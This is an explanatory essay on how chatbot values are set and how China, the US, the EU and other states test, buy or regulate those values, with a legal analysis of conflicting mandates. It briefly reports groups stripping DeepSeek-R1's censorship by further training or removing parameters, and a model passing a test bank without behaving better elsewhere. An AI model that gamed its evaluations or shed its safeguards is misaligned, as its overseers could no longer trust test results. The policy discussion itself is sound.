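# When Governments Disagree About One AI Model's Values

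## How a model comes to have values, and what it means for a state to approve them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, answer questions about politics, history and morals for people in most countries. Some governments now set value requirements, which are demands about what a model may say, favour, refuse or disclose. Others test models against such demands or buy only models that meet them. Developers usually train one model and offer it in many places, so several governments make demands of the same model. A state approves a model's values when it accepts them through any official act, whether a filing, a certificate, a purchase or a formal vote.

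If people in Beijing, Berlin and Texas ask the same model what happened at Tiananmen Square, a different rule bears on each reply. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". German criminal law punishes certain claims about history, above all Holocaust denial. A Texas statute in force since January 2026 forbids AI systems developed with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights. Only the Chinese rule clearly calls for something other than an ordinary factual answer, which is well within the limits of the German and Texan rules.

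The question comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave. The reply OpenAI wants describes pro-democracy protests and a massacre in 1989, and adds that China heavily censors the subject. OpenAI gives two examples of replies it rejects, a bare refusal and a pleasant paragraph about monuments and national pride that leaves out the protests. Noels, Bied and colleagues (*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, 2025) call refusal "hard" censorship and omission "soft" censorship. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and found some censorship everywhere, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience.

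### Four layers

Developers set a chatbot's values at four points, and some of these are much easier than others to change for a single country.

Training data is the first influence on a model's values. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents, and it has little chance to learn what the developer leaves out. The filtering can be crude, such as counting "dirty words" to screen out adult websites. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment techniques, cites as an example a Financial Times article reporting that Chinese companies begin their censorship at this stage, using keyword lists and removing "problematic" information.

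Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. People often compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, so its values are implicit in thousands of small choices. Constitutional AI instead starts from a written list of principles. The model revises its own answers to follow these principles and learns from the revisions. An AI judge then uses the same principles to give the feedback that human raters would otherwise give. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, prefer this method because people can read, cite and dispute a document.

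Something still has to interpret the document during training. Swiss researchers who built the open model *Apertus* (2025) wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, drawing on national values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. They gave the full Charter to Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it grade answers to controversial questions on a scale of 1 to 9. Training rewarded each answer according to the share of ten reference answers to the same question that scored no higher. So Apertus learned Swiss values from the judgments of a Chinese company's model. The researchers tested the grader on answers of deliberately decreasing quality, but they had used the same Qwen model to produce those answers, so the test was unlikely to reveal any bias of Qwen's own.

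The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places before a conversation, usually hidden from the user. OpenAI uses it for rules that vary by product or by user characteristics, such as age.

Input and output filters are separate software that checks what the user types and what the model replies. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) illustrates the difference between filters and training with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. In DeepSeek's official app, filters on the server interrupt or overwrite replies about the 1989 protests or Taiwan's status. The weights themselves also produce political refusals, which outside groups have reduced by training the model further on factual answers or by removing the parameters most associated with censorship. These groups report that the model's other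 abilities largely survive. A user of the app in Beijing therefore faces both kinds of restriction, while a user in Berlin or Texas who runs a modified copy may face neither. With a closed model, outsiders see only the final answer and cannot reliably tell whether filters or training produced it.

The cost of a change falls steeply from the first layer to the last. The middle two columns follow the ratings in *Position*, which groups system prompts and filters as run-time controls.

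| Layer | Access a change needs | Computing power | Can a developer change it for one country alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The pre-training pipeline | Very high | Only by training a separate model |
| Post-training | The model's weights | Moderate to high | Yes, as a separately tuned variant |
| System prompt | Run-time access | Negligible to moderate | Yes, if the provider knows where the user is |
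| Filters | Run-time access | Negligible to moderate | Yes, on the same condition |

Cost already affects what governments get. OpenAI is making a custom ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates by fine-tuning (a short round of extra post-training) because retraining would cost more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, which relies on reporting by Semafor.

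### The written text

A value specification is a written description of how a model should behave. Developers train the model towards it, test against it and sometimes publish it. The best-known current example is the Model Spec, last updated on August 18, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI ranks instructions on five levels, from "root" at the top through "system", "developer" and "user" to "guideline", and higher levels override lower ones. This matters for the three users because the Tiananmen example falls under the heading "No topic is off limits", which has only guideline authority. OpenAI promises that localization in its own consumer products will never override principles above that level, except to comply with the law. A neighbouring rule on objectivity ranks above guideline level, but the legal exception applies to it too. In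 *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI says it will tell the user, in each response, what type of content it left out for legal reasons and why.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. Willison (2026) put its length at over 35,000 tokens (word fragments), more than ten times that of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. These values enter the model mainly through post-training, so a government that looked only at the prompt would not find them.

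Company staff approve both OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and a group from several departments signs off on it, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). Anthropic's process is less clear. The essay *Open problems with Claude's constitution* notes that the document doesn't specify who is in charge of amendments or who must approve them. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) answers the question of who decides with "Anthropic decides."

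### Propose and ratify

One proposal would take that decision out of company hands by having an AI system, or its developer, draft the values and a human body accept or reject the draft. Only an accepted text would go into training. Few parliaments could write 35,000 tokens of guidance for a chatbot, but a representative body can vote on a draft and send it back. The drafting step already exists in a modest form, since Anthropic lists several Claude models among the contributors to Claude's constitution. Ratification, meaning approval by a body that claims authority to bind others to the text, is still missing.

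In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that however carefully Anthropic drafts its constitution, the text lacks the tie to a political community that gives law its legitimacy. Public input alone does not create that tie. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about a thousand Americans to contribute principles, and researchers trained a model on the result. The public's text put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility than Anthropic's own. But the participants proposed the principles and the company decided whether to use them, which reverses the roles in propose-and-ratify. The model *Thomson* (2026) was instead aligned to a constitution from an open public project. Such a project lets people contribute and object, but gives nobody a binding vote.

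Beltoft and colleagues have the most detailed design, with Denmark as their example. Citizens propose provisions, and a committee of developers and citizens votes on them. They simulated the process with 1,000 citizens and 50 committee seats, half of them for developers. As long as no more than 55 percent of citizens were trying to get harmful provisions adopted, at least nine tenths of the adopted provisions were harmless in at least 95 percent of runs. Much of that resilience comes from the assumption that every developer is honest. When at least three quarters of citizens were hostile and developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer, almost all the provisions adopted in a typical run were harmful.

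The design also rests on a deeper assumption that limits it to a single country. Each simulated provision has a hidden true label, harmful or not harmful, and honest members vote according to their best guess at it. This simplification is tolerable within one country, but it fails between China and Germany because the two governments disagree about the label itself. A frank paragraph on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown is harmful under China's rules but ordinary history under Germany's. Abiri's argument has the same limit. A political community can give a text authority only for its own members, so even a fair Danish vote would give a model no authority in Beijing.

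Propose-and-ratify therefore presupposes one ratifying body, but the world has about 200 states. Suppose all 193 members of the United Nations had to accept one text. If each had a 99 percent chance of accepting a given clause, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about one in seven. At 95 percent, it would be about one in 20,000. Real states act in blocs, which improves the odds for uncontroversial clauses but doesn't help a clause that one government flatly opposes. If each state instead ratified its own text, the developer would have about 200 valid mandates for one set of weights, and the procedure would give it no way to choose among them.

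Beltoft and colleagues recognize the problem but choose not to solve it in the document. They mark conflicts between legal systems as "underdetermined" and say that the model should operate lawfully wherever it is, with whoever deploys it working out the rest. They argue that a national committee that settled such conflicts would claim authority over legal orders it does not govern. That is a fair point, but for the user in Beijing, "operate lawfully" means that the model stays silent about 1989. Under the ratified text, each government therefore decides the questions on which states disagree most.

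### Four things called approval

States rarely vote on a text, and people use "approving a model" to describe at least four different government acts, each of which endorses something different.

A licence to enter a market, such as the filing that China requires of public chatbots, permits a provider to offer a service in one territory under set conditions. It does not mean that the state praises the service. A licence for an app also covers the filters added to the model, so we can infer little from it about the same weights when someone in another country downloads them.

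A state that approves a model because it passed a test is endorsing a sample of answers from one version on one occasion. Those answers are limited evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. In explaining why its models fall short of its Model Spec, OpenAI concedes that no training can cover every situation, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Models also change quickly. OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, partly to cut unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and updated it again thirteen days later, so a certificate issued in early March would soon have described a version that users no longer had.

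A state that sets conditions of purchase acts as a customer. In July 2025 the US president ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and Estonia is piloting a ChatGPT for students that follows the local curriculum. In setting such conditions, a state approves a product for its own offices or schools without restricting what other chatbots may say. Its role is less clear when it wants a product for the whole public. One of Semafor's sources said the Emirates want their version of ChatGPT to project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

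A vote on the text endorses the words but not the model. It goes further than the other three acts because it also endorses the reasons behind the model's answers. However, OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and the document covers the model but not the filters or other product features around it. The company's release notes also list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026, so a legislature that took a year to ratify the text would be voting on an outdated version.

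No state is publicly known to have held such a vote on a widely used model. The nearest case is a Swiss survey. The Apertus developers asked 163 residents, recruited online and through a university laboratory, how far chatbots should follow each article of the Charter. Average agreement was 97.3 percent excluding neutral answers and about 91 percent including them. The developers concluded that the Charter "captures shared Swiss values". But few people anywhere would reject articles such as "Preventing Harm" and "Respectful Communication", and agreeing with "Preventing Harm" does not settle what the model should tell a user who asks about Tiananmen Square. A survey also cannot oblige a developer to change anything.

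## What governments require of a model's values

Governments that set requirements for a model's values check different things. Chinese regulators test a chatbot's answers, and a national standard sets the passing score. The US government attaches conditions to the models it buys, and in July 2026 one of its agencies proposed treating hidden ideological steering as consumer deception. The European Union requires the largest developers and platforms to assess the risks their products create, but mostly lets them decide what answers those products give. A developer with one model worldwide can file paperwork in any number of countries, but it will struggle to give each government the answers it prefers.

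### China: a pass mark for answers

China's basic regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company develops without offering them to that public. Article 4 requires services to uphold core socialist values and bans content that incites subversion of the state, harms the national image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a safety assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In practice, this applies to any chatbot open to the general public.

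Filing works as a licence, because a chatbot cannot lawfully open to the public without it. The provider tests its own service and submits the results, and officials run their own tests before the regulator adds the service to a public list. A company that builds an app on a listed model goes through a lighter registration. A provider that breaks the rules after launch faces a warning, an order to correct the fault or a suspension, as well as any penalties under the cybersecurity and data laws. For most companies, being unable to launch is a greater sanction than any of these.

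GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), sets figures for how often a model may go wrong, which the measures do not. It has been in force since November 2025. GB/T marks a recommended standard, so failing it is not in itself an offence. But its drafters wrote it to support filing and testing, so a provider that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it. The drafters included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and some of the companies that take the test, among them Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek.

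An appendix sorts 31 types of risk into five groups, and a provider must write a minimum number of test questions for each type.

| Group of risks | Types | Examples | Test questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, obscenity, false and harmful information | At least 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender, age or health | At least 50 |
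| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets | At least 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy | At least 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Content far from science or "mainstream perception", useless answers | At least 20 |

The rules start with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a web domain or an open dataset, the provider must check a random sample of it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", which mainly means that it falls into one of the first four groups, the provider may not use the source. The provider must repeat the check after collection, with the same limit. A foreign news site that often reports on Taiwan's status could therefore be excluded entirely, including its pages on unrelated topics such as sports.

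The remaining data goes through filters. Assessors then check at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96 percent of them must be clean. They also check at least a tenth of all the data with software, and 98 percent of that sample must be clean. Providers that use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The Chinese word for "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which must cover every language the service supports. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, put them to the model and count the answers that contain none of the 31 risks. They do this once by hand and once with keyword software or a classifier, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of these risks both times.

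The score under the standard is based on the model's "original content", before any other processing, so a provider cannot raise a poor score by adding a filter to the app. This gives companies a reason to build the restrictions into the weights, as was done in DeepSeek-R1 before the standard existed. Anyone who downloads such weights also receives part of a Chinese value requirement.

The 90 percent test has two weaknesses. First, it pools all 31 risks into one score, so in a bank of 2,000 questions with 50 on inciting subversion, a model that failed all 50 would lose only about 2.5 points. Officials who run their own tests before accepting a filing are unlikely to be so lenient. Second, the provider writes the questions, and the standard suggests improving the model on a bank of risky questions and then testing it again. A model can learn to pass such a test without behaving better on other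 questions. Providers must update the banks at least once a month, but this helps only a little if the same company writes the new questions.

### Refusing and answering in China

Chinese providers also have to limit how often their models refuse. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. To test this, the provider keeps two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One holds questions the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the groups on socialist values and discrimination. The other holds questions it should answer, about China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, and about gender, age, occupation and health. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. If they draw 300 from each, the model must refuse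 at least 285 from the first bank and may refuse no more than 15 from the second.

A model therefore cannot pass by refusing every question about Chinese politics. The cap on refusals pushes providers away from what Noels and colleagues call hard censorship and towards soft censorship, in which the model answers fluently but leaves things out. The list of risks names no historical event, so the provider has to decide whether a question about 1989 belongs in the bank for answering or the bank for refusing, presumably based on what officials will accept. If the provider puts it in the bank for answering, the pleasant paragraph about monuments that OpenAI's Model Spec rejects would probably pass, and the frank account that OpenAI wants would probably fail.

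After launch, a provider must still update its library of at least 10,000 keywords every week and employ people to monitor the service. It must also repeat its own assessment after each important update to the model, which, at least on paper, prevents a certificate for an old version from being used for a new one. The provider must announce that it will suspend users who keep entering illegal content. Even a model that runs on a phone needs a module that screens the output against keywords and stores logs.

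It is uncertain whether companies do all this. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who published an English version in May 2026, wrote that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition" and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. Their remark follows a comment on personal information and copyrighted works in training data, and it best fits the rules on those. Under the Standardization Administration of China text, assessors draw 4,000 random items from all the training data, and the provider needs consent or another legal ground for every piece of personal information in them. Hardly any model trained on the open web could meet that requirement. The political tests are much easier to run, and the regulator has more reason to insist on them.

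### United States: conditions of purchase

American federal law has no counterpart to the Chinese filing. President Trump's July 2025 Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), governs which language models federal agencies may buy. Its stated concern is that ideological biases or social agendas built into models can make their output less accurate. The order sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, among other things. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, according to the summary in *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, an entry in ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. National security systems can receive exceptions.

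The order applies only to AI that the government buys. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage saying the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". The neutrality the order calls for leans to one side, because the ideas it lists as objectionable (critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism) are all themes of the American left.

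The two principles were too broad for agencies to apply without instructions, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo requires vendors seeking federal contracts to measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to rewrite their purchasing policies, and the memo doesn't cover models that a contractor uses only incidentally for its own administration, as Mondaq's *In bid to ban woke AI, White House imposes transparency requirements* explains. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

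Fiddler AI, which sells AI monitoring tools, says in its post *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI* that compliance affects a vendor's eligibility and payment, and that an agency can end a contract over a breach. Under the order itself, a vendor that loses a contract this way also pays to take its model out of service.

The judgment therefore rests largely on documents that the vendor supplies. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo because vendors evaluate themselves and existing contracts get little scrutiny. Chinese providers also test themselves first, but against fixed thresholds, and officials check afterwards. American vendors choose their own measure of bias, which makes the requirement easier to meet but also hard to predict, because an official who dislikes an answer can cite two principles that can be interpreted very broadly.

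### United States: steering as deception

A year later, on July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, released its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business conduct and applies to chatbots sold to anyone.

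The FTC argues that AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers and serve the user's own purposes, and that customers reasonably believe this. A company that secretly trains its model towards some other goal therefore misleads them, even if no sentence in its advertising is false. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the FTC's example of a developer who trains a model to distort factual answers so as to correct "historical injustices". Ordinary errors, such as inventing a court case because the technology is imperfect, are not deception unless the company misrepresented how often they happen.

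A company can avoid liability by telling users what its model aims for, but the notice must be prominent and lasting enough to change what they expect. A line in the terms of service, or a single notice that later marketing contradicts, may not be enough. Few users of Claude will have read its constitution, so publication alone might not satisfy the FTC. OpenAI's promise to tell users in each response what it left out for legal reasons comes closer to meeting the proposal.

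The FTC applies the same reasoning to state law. Colorado's AI Act originally put broad duties on AI companies to avoid outputs with a disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group, even if unintended. The FTC objects that the revised version may still make developers liable for discrimination by their customers, and that a developer might adjust its model's outputs to avoid that liability. Complying with Colorado's law would be no defence if users did not know about the adjustment. The proposal also treats state laws as preempted (overridden by federal law) to the extent that they conflict with Section 5. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the FTC's view that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with the FTC Act. In 2025 the agency had also warned companies about changing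 Americans' services to satisfy foreign law.

Critics first question the idea of an accurate model. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American groups that campaign on free expression and digital rights, argue that developers have no unaltered version to return to, because post-training always involves choosing which answers to prefer. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), similarly argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build models and what "accurate" means for a model.

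This argument is right about models but does not quite defeat the FTC's theory, because a customer can be deceived about a product's purpose even when no neutral product exists. If a company advertised a chatbot as impartial and had secretly trained it to favour one party, ordinary consumer law would cover the case without any theory of truth. The trouble is that the FTC infers a general promise of accuracy from the way companies market chatbots, and then treats any undisclosed aim as a breach. Free Press (2026), a media-policy group, points out that the agency must show a material misrepresentation likely to mislead customers who act reasonably, and that its earlier AI cases concerned specific deceptive claims about products.

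The campaigners' constitutional argument is stronger. The First Amendment protects a publisher's choices about what to include, and the Supreme Court applied that protection to social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The three groups imagine an agency telling newspapers to drop any undisclosed ideological aim or print a permanent disclaimer the agency finds sufficient. They expect nobody would call this consumer protection, and they add that a later commission could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines. But they accept that the 2025 purchasing order may well be lawful for models the government buys. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it targets misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

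The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. If a hiring model underrates qualified women because of skewed training data, correcting it makes the ranking more accurate. The "historical injustices" example covers a much smaller set of cases, in which a developer does change the facts.

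The proposal had a short comment period, which closed on July 31. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reported afterwards that the agency had set no date for a final text, and as of December 2026 no final version is publicly known. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. A final version would tell companies which cases the FTC intends to bring, but a court would still have to accept its legal theory. Companies may adapt before then, and the law firm briefing *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws*, from Steptoe, already suggests that developers consider whether complying with state laws changes what users expect from their models.

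### European Union: duties to assess risk

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all member states and treats the model behind a chatbot as a "general-purpose AI model". Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them for "systemic risks", reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these duties prescribes a particular answer to any question, and the separate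 duty to mark AI-generated content concerns its origin.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, regulates the service around the model. Its strictest tier covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess each year how their service might spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public health or minors. They must then take reasonable measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission reportedly placed ChatGPT in this tier in August 2026. The duties start four months after a service is designated, so OpenAI's first assessment would be due around December. Other EU and national laws define what content is illegal, so the assessment has to cover Holocaust denial because Germany bans it.

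A Chinese official can mark an answer wrong, whereas a European one mostly checks whether the company has looked for risks and responded sensibly. In Europe, two companies could respond differently to the same election risk, one by declining to give voting advice and the other by linking to every party's programme, and both might comply.

Critics doubt that the difference matters much in practice. *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"* (Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, 2025) points to how broad the terms are. Systemic risks under the AI Act include negative effects on "society as a whole". The voluntary code of practice that explains the duties lists "radicalising" and "hateful" content among potential risks, which could cover lawful opinions on immigration or Gaza. A company facing a fine for failing to reduce an undefined risk will find it cheapest to block the whole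 topic, so speech the state might want suppressed can disappear without a government order.

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt's clearest case comes from the Netherlands. In October 2025, ahead of national elections, the Dutch data protection authority warned that chatbots from OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and others gave "unreliable and clearly biased" voting advice that favoured certain parties. It suggested this might breach the AI Act and passed its findings to the European Commission. The two writers see this as the same complaint Trump makes, that chatbots do not produce the political content officials think they should. They also ask why a chatbot should be more neutral than a partisan newspaper.

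One answer is that a voter who asks a chatbot for help usually expects advice that fits their own views, which a newspaper with a known political line doesn't promise. This is close to the FTC's argument about user expectations, as the critics say. Their evidence that the duties already change what chatbots answer is weaker. Their examples under the Digital Services Act concern social media, such as official threats to close platforms after riots in France. Companies also refuse lawful questions for their own reasons, and the two authors report that refusals on controversial topics have fallen since 2024, while the EU's rules grew stricter. They rank the EU a close second to the United States, among six large economies, for AI policies that respect free expression. The risk they describe depends on how the Commission uses its powers, and it has been able to fine model developers only since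 August 2026.

### India, Vietnam and Turkey

India briefly went further than the EU. On March 1, 2024, shortly after Google's Gemini had offended the government with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the technology ministry issued an advisory to online platforms. It told anyone offering an "under-tested" or unreliable model to Indian users to get the government's explicit permission first. The advisory set out no test, so officials would have decided case by case. Start-ups and investors protested, and lawyers questioned whether an advisory could create such a duty. Two weeks later the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement. The new version still asked companies to label unreliable models and to make sure their models did not discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections. Platforms that ignored it risked losing their legal protection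 for content that users post.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, sorts systems by risk, much as the EU does, and has providers classify their own systems initially. It also bans using AI to create or spread fake content that could seriously harm national security or public order. A separate cybersecurity law prohibits online propaganda against the state, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Developers therefore face content requirements similar to China's, but without a published pass mark or a cap on refusals.

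A state can make such demands without an AI law. In July 2025, a Turkish court partly blocked xAI's chatbot Grok over insults to President Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values. General laws on insult, defamation or sedition apply to a model's output almost everywhere, and a developer usually learns exactly what they require only after an answer has caused offence.

### The requirements side by side

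| Regime | What the state judges | Who judges, and when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures and GB/T 45654-2025 | Answers, refusals and training data, against numerical thresholds | The provider and then officials, before launch, with the provider reassessing after important updates | No filing, so no public launch, and later correction orders or suspension |
| United States: purchasing order and memo | Truth-seeking and neutrality, largely through the vendor's disclosures | The purchasing agency, before and during a contract | Lost eligibility, payment or contract |
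| United States: FTC statement (proposed) | Undisclosed steering, compared with what users expect | The FTC and the courts, after the product is on sale | Enforcement under Section 5, if a court accepts the theory |
| EU: AI Act | Documentation, and for the most capable models the handling of systemic risks | The European Commission, throughout the model's life | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
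| EU: Digital Services Act, strictest tier | Yearly risk assessments, countermeasures and audits | Independent auditors and the Commission, every year | Up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover |
| India: 2024 advisory, as revised | Labels on unreliable models, bias and threats to elections | The technology ministry, after launch (before launch in the withdrawn version) | Possible loss of legal protection for users' content |
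| Vietnam: AI law and cybersecurity law | Risk class of the system, and banned content | The provider first, then the authorities | Penalties under general law |

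## When two approvals truly conflict

Two approvals truly conflict when no single course of conduct satisfies both states. This is rare compared with other differences between value requirements, most of which only add time and paperwork for the developer. For example, China's pass mark and the EU's risk assessments have little in common, but one company can satisfy both by passing the test and writing the assessment.

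Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a war, and several states have rules on the answer. The rules below are invented.

| Relation | One state's rule | Another state's rule | How to satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule is stricter | Give the number of civilian dead | Give the number and its source | Follow the stricter rule |
| The rules differ but are compatible | Give the number of civilian dead | Name the decorated soldiers | Do both |
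| The rules are incompatible | Give the number of civilian dead | Give no casualty figures | Impossible in one answer |

A company that meets only the strictest requirements may still breach a mandate specific to one place, as Etemad (2026) warns in *SCITUS*, a framework for complying with Canada's federal and provincial AI rules. This can happen when a company treats every difference between rules as a matter of strictness, as companies sometimes do. For example, more careful sourcing does not satisfy a requirement that the answer include the soldiers' names.

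Checking the rules only in pairs can also miss a conflict. If one state caps answers about elections at 50 words, and two others each require their own 30-word notice, an answer can satisfy any two of these rules but not all three, because the two notices together take 60 words.

### The Hartford Fire test

American law has a precise definition of conflict, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen states had sued a group of insurers under antitrust law, including some London reinsurers, which are companies that insure other insurers. The states alleged that the reinsurers had agreed among themselves to stop covering pollution risks in North America, which left most Californian businesses unable to buy that cover. The reinsurers replied that Parliament had its own system for regulating their market and that British law allowed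 what they had done. The British government supported them.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that there was no conflict. Justice Souter wrote that there is no conflict when a company regulated by two states "can comply with the laws of both". British law permitted the agreement but did not require it, so the reinsurers could have obeyed American law without breaking British law. The US government had suggested a slightly wider test, which would also have found a conflict where obeying American law frustrated a clear policy of the foreign government. Under Souter's opinion, that is not enough, even if the foreign state has a strong policy of permitting or encouraging the conduct.

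Under this test, a permission never conflicts with a ban. German law lets a chatbot give a frank account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown but does not require it to, so a developer could apply China's ban on such accounts everywhere without breaking German law, even if German users disliked the result. The test therefore favours whichever state forbids more, because a state that protects speech by not restricting it has issued no command for a court to weigh.

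Justice Scalia saw this problem in his dissent. He called the majority's definition "breathtakingly broad" and predicted needless clashes with America's closest trading partners. In his view, two laws conflict whenever they give different rules for deciding the same dispute, and by that standard China's and Germany's laws plainly do.

Scalia also objected to the order of the majority's argument. The majority had taken its definition from a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law*, an influential summary of the law by American scholars. Scalia read the comment as applying only after a court has found it reasonable for both states to regulate the conduct. He would have decided whether it was reasonable first, based on where the activity took place, who carried it out and how strong each state's interest was. He found the American claim so weak on these points that he would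 have dismissed it.

Scalia's remedy did not last. In 2004 the Court called this kind of case-by-case weighing "too complex to prove workable", and the 2018 edition of the Restatement dropped it. A law clerk who worked on the case later pointed out, in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, that Scalia had quoted the factors selectively, leaving out the one about effects inside the regulating state, which favoured the United States. Scholars disagreed about the decision. Andreas Lowenfeld, who had drafted the Restatement section and acted for some of the reinsurers, complained that "redefining the word 'conflict'" would not make the underlying issues go away. *The Supreme Court and International Law*, a commentary printed after his, concluded that the Court had got the law right.

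The majority's definition is more useful to a developer. Almost any two legal systems would decide some dispute differently, so conflicts are nearly everywhere under Scalia's definition, including many that a company can live with. But his point about order is still important, because the majority's test does not identify which states have a legitimate claim to be heard.

### The same test in formal terms

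For each question *q* and each country *u* where a user might ask it, let C(*u*) be the group of states that claim authority over what that user sees, normally the user's own state and sometimes others. For each state *s* in C(*u*), let A(*s*, *q*, *u*) be the set of answers to *q* that *s* accepts for a user in *u*. An answer is everything the user receives, including a refusal, a notice or a hidden mark in the text.

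- A uniform policy works for question *q* if at least one answer belongs to A(*s*, *q*, *u*) for every country *u* and every state *s* in C(*u*).
- National versions work for question *q* if, for each country *u* taken separately, at least one answer belongs to A(*s*, *q*, *u*) for every state *s* in C(*u*).

Whenever a uniform policy works, national versions work too, since a developer could give every country the same answer. But national versions often work where a uniform policy doesn't. Even if no single answer suits every state, a company can obey every law by answering differently in different places, as long as each country has an answer that suits all the states claiming authority there. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's test, the states' requirements then do not truly conflict, even though no uniform policy can meet them all.

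If every state claimed authority only over its own users, each group C(*u*) would have a single member, and national versions would always work as long as no state contradicted itself. So a true conflict over an answer requires two authorities with claims on the same user. This happens when a state makes an extraterritorial requirement, a demand about conduct or users outside its borders. It also happens in a country with several levels of government, which is why the Federal Trade Commission can object to Colorado's law.

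Scalia's question about reasonableness decides which states belong in C(*u*). The majority's test starts after that, with the list already fixed.

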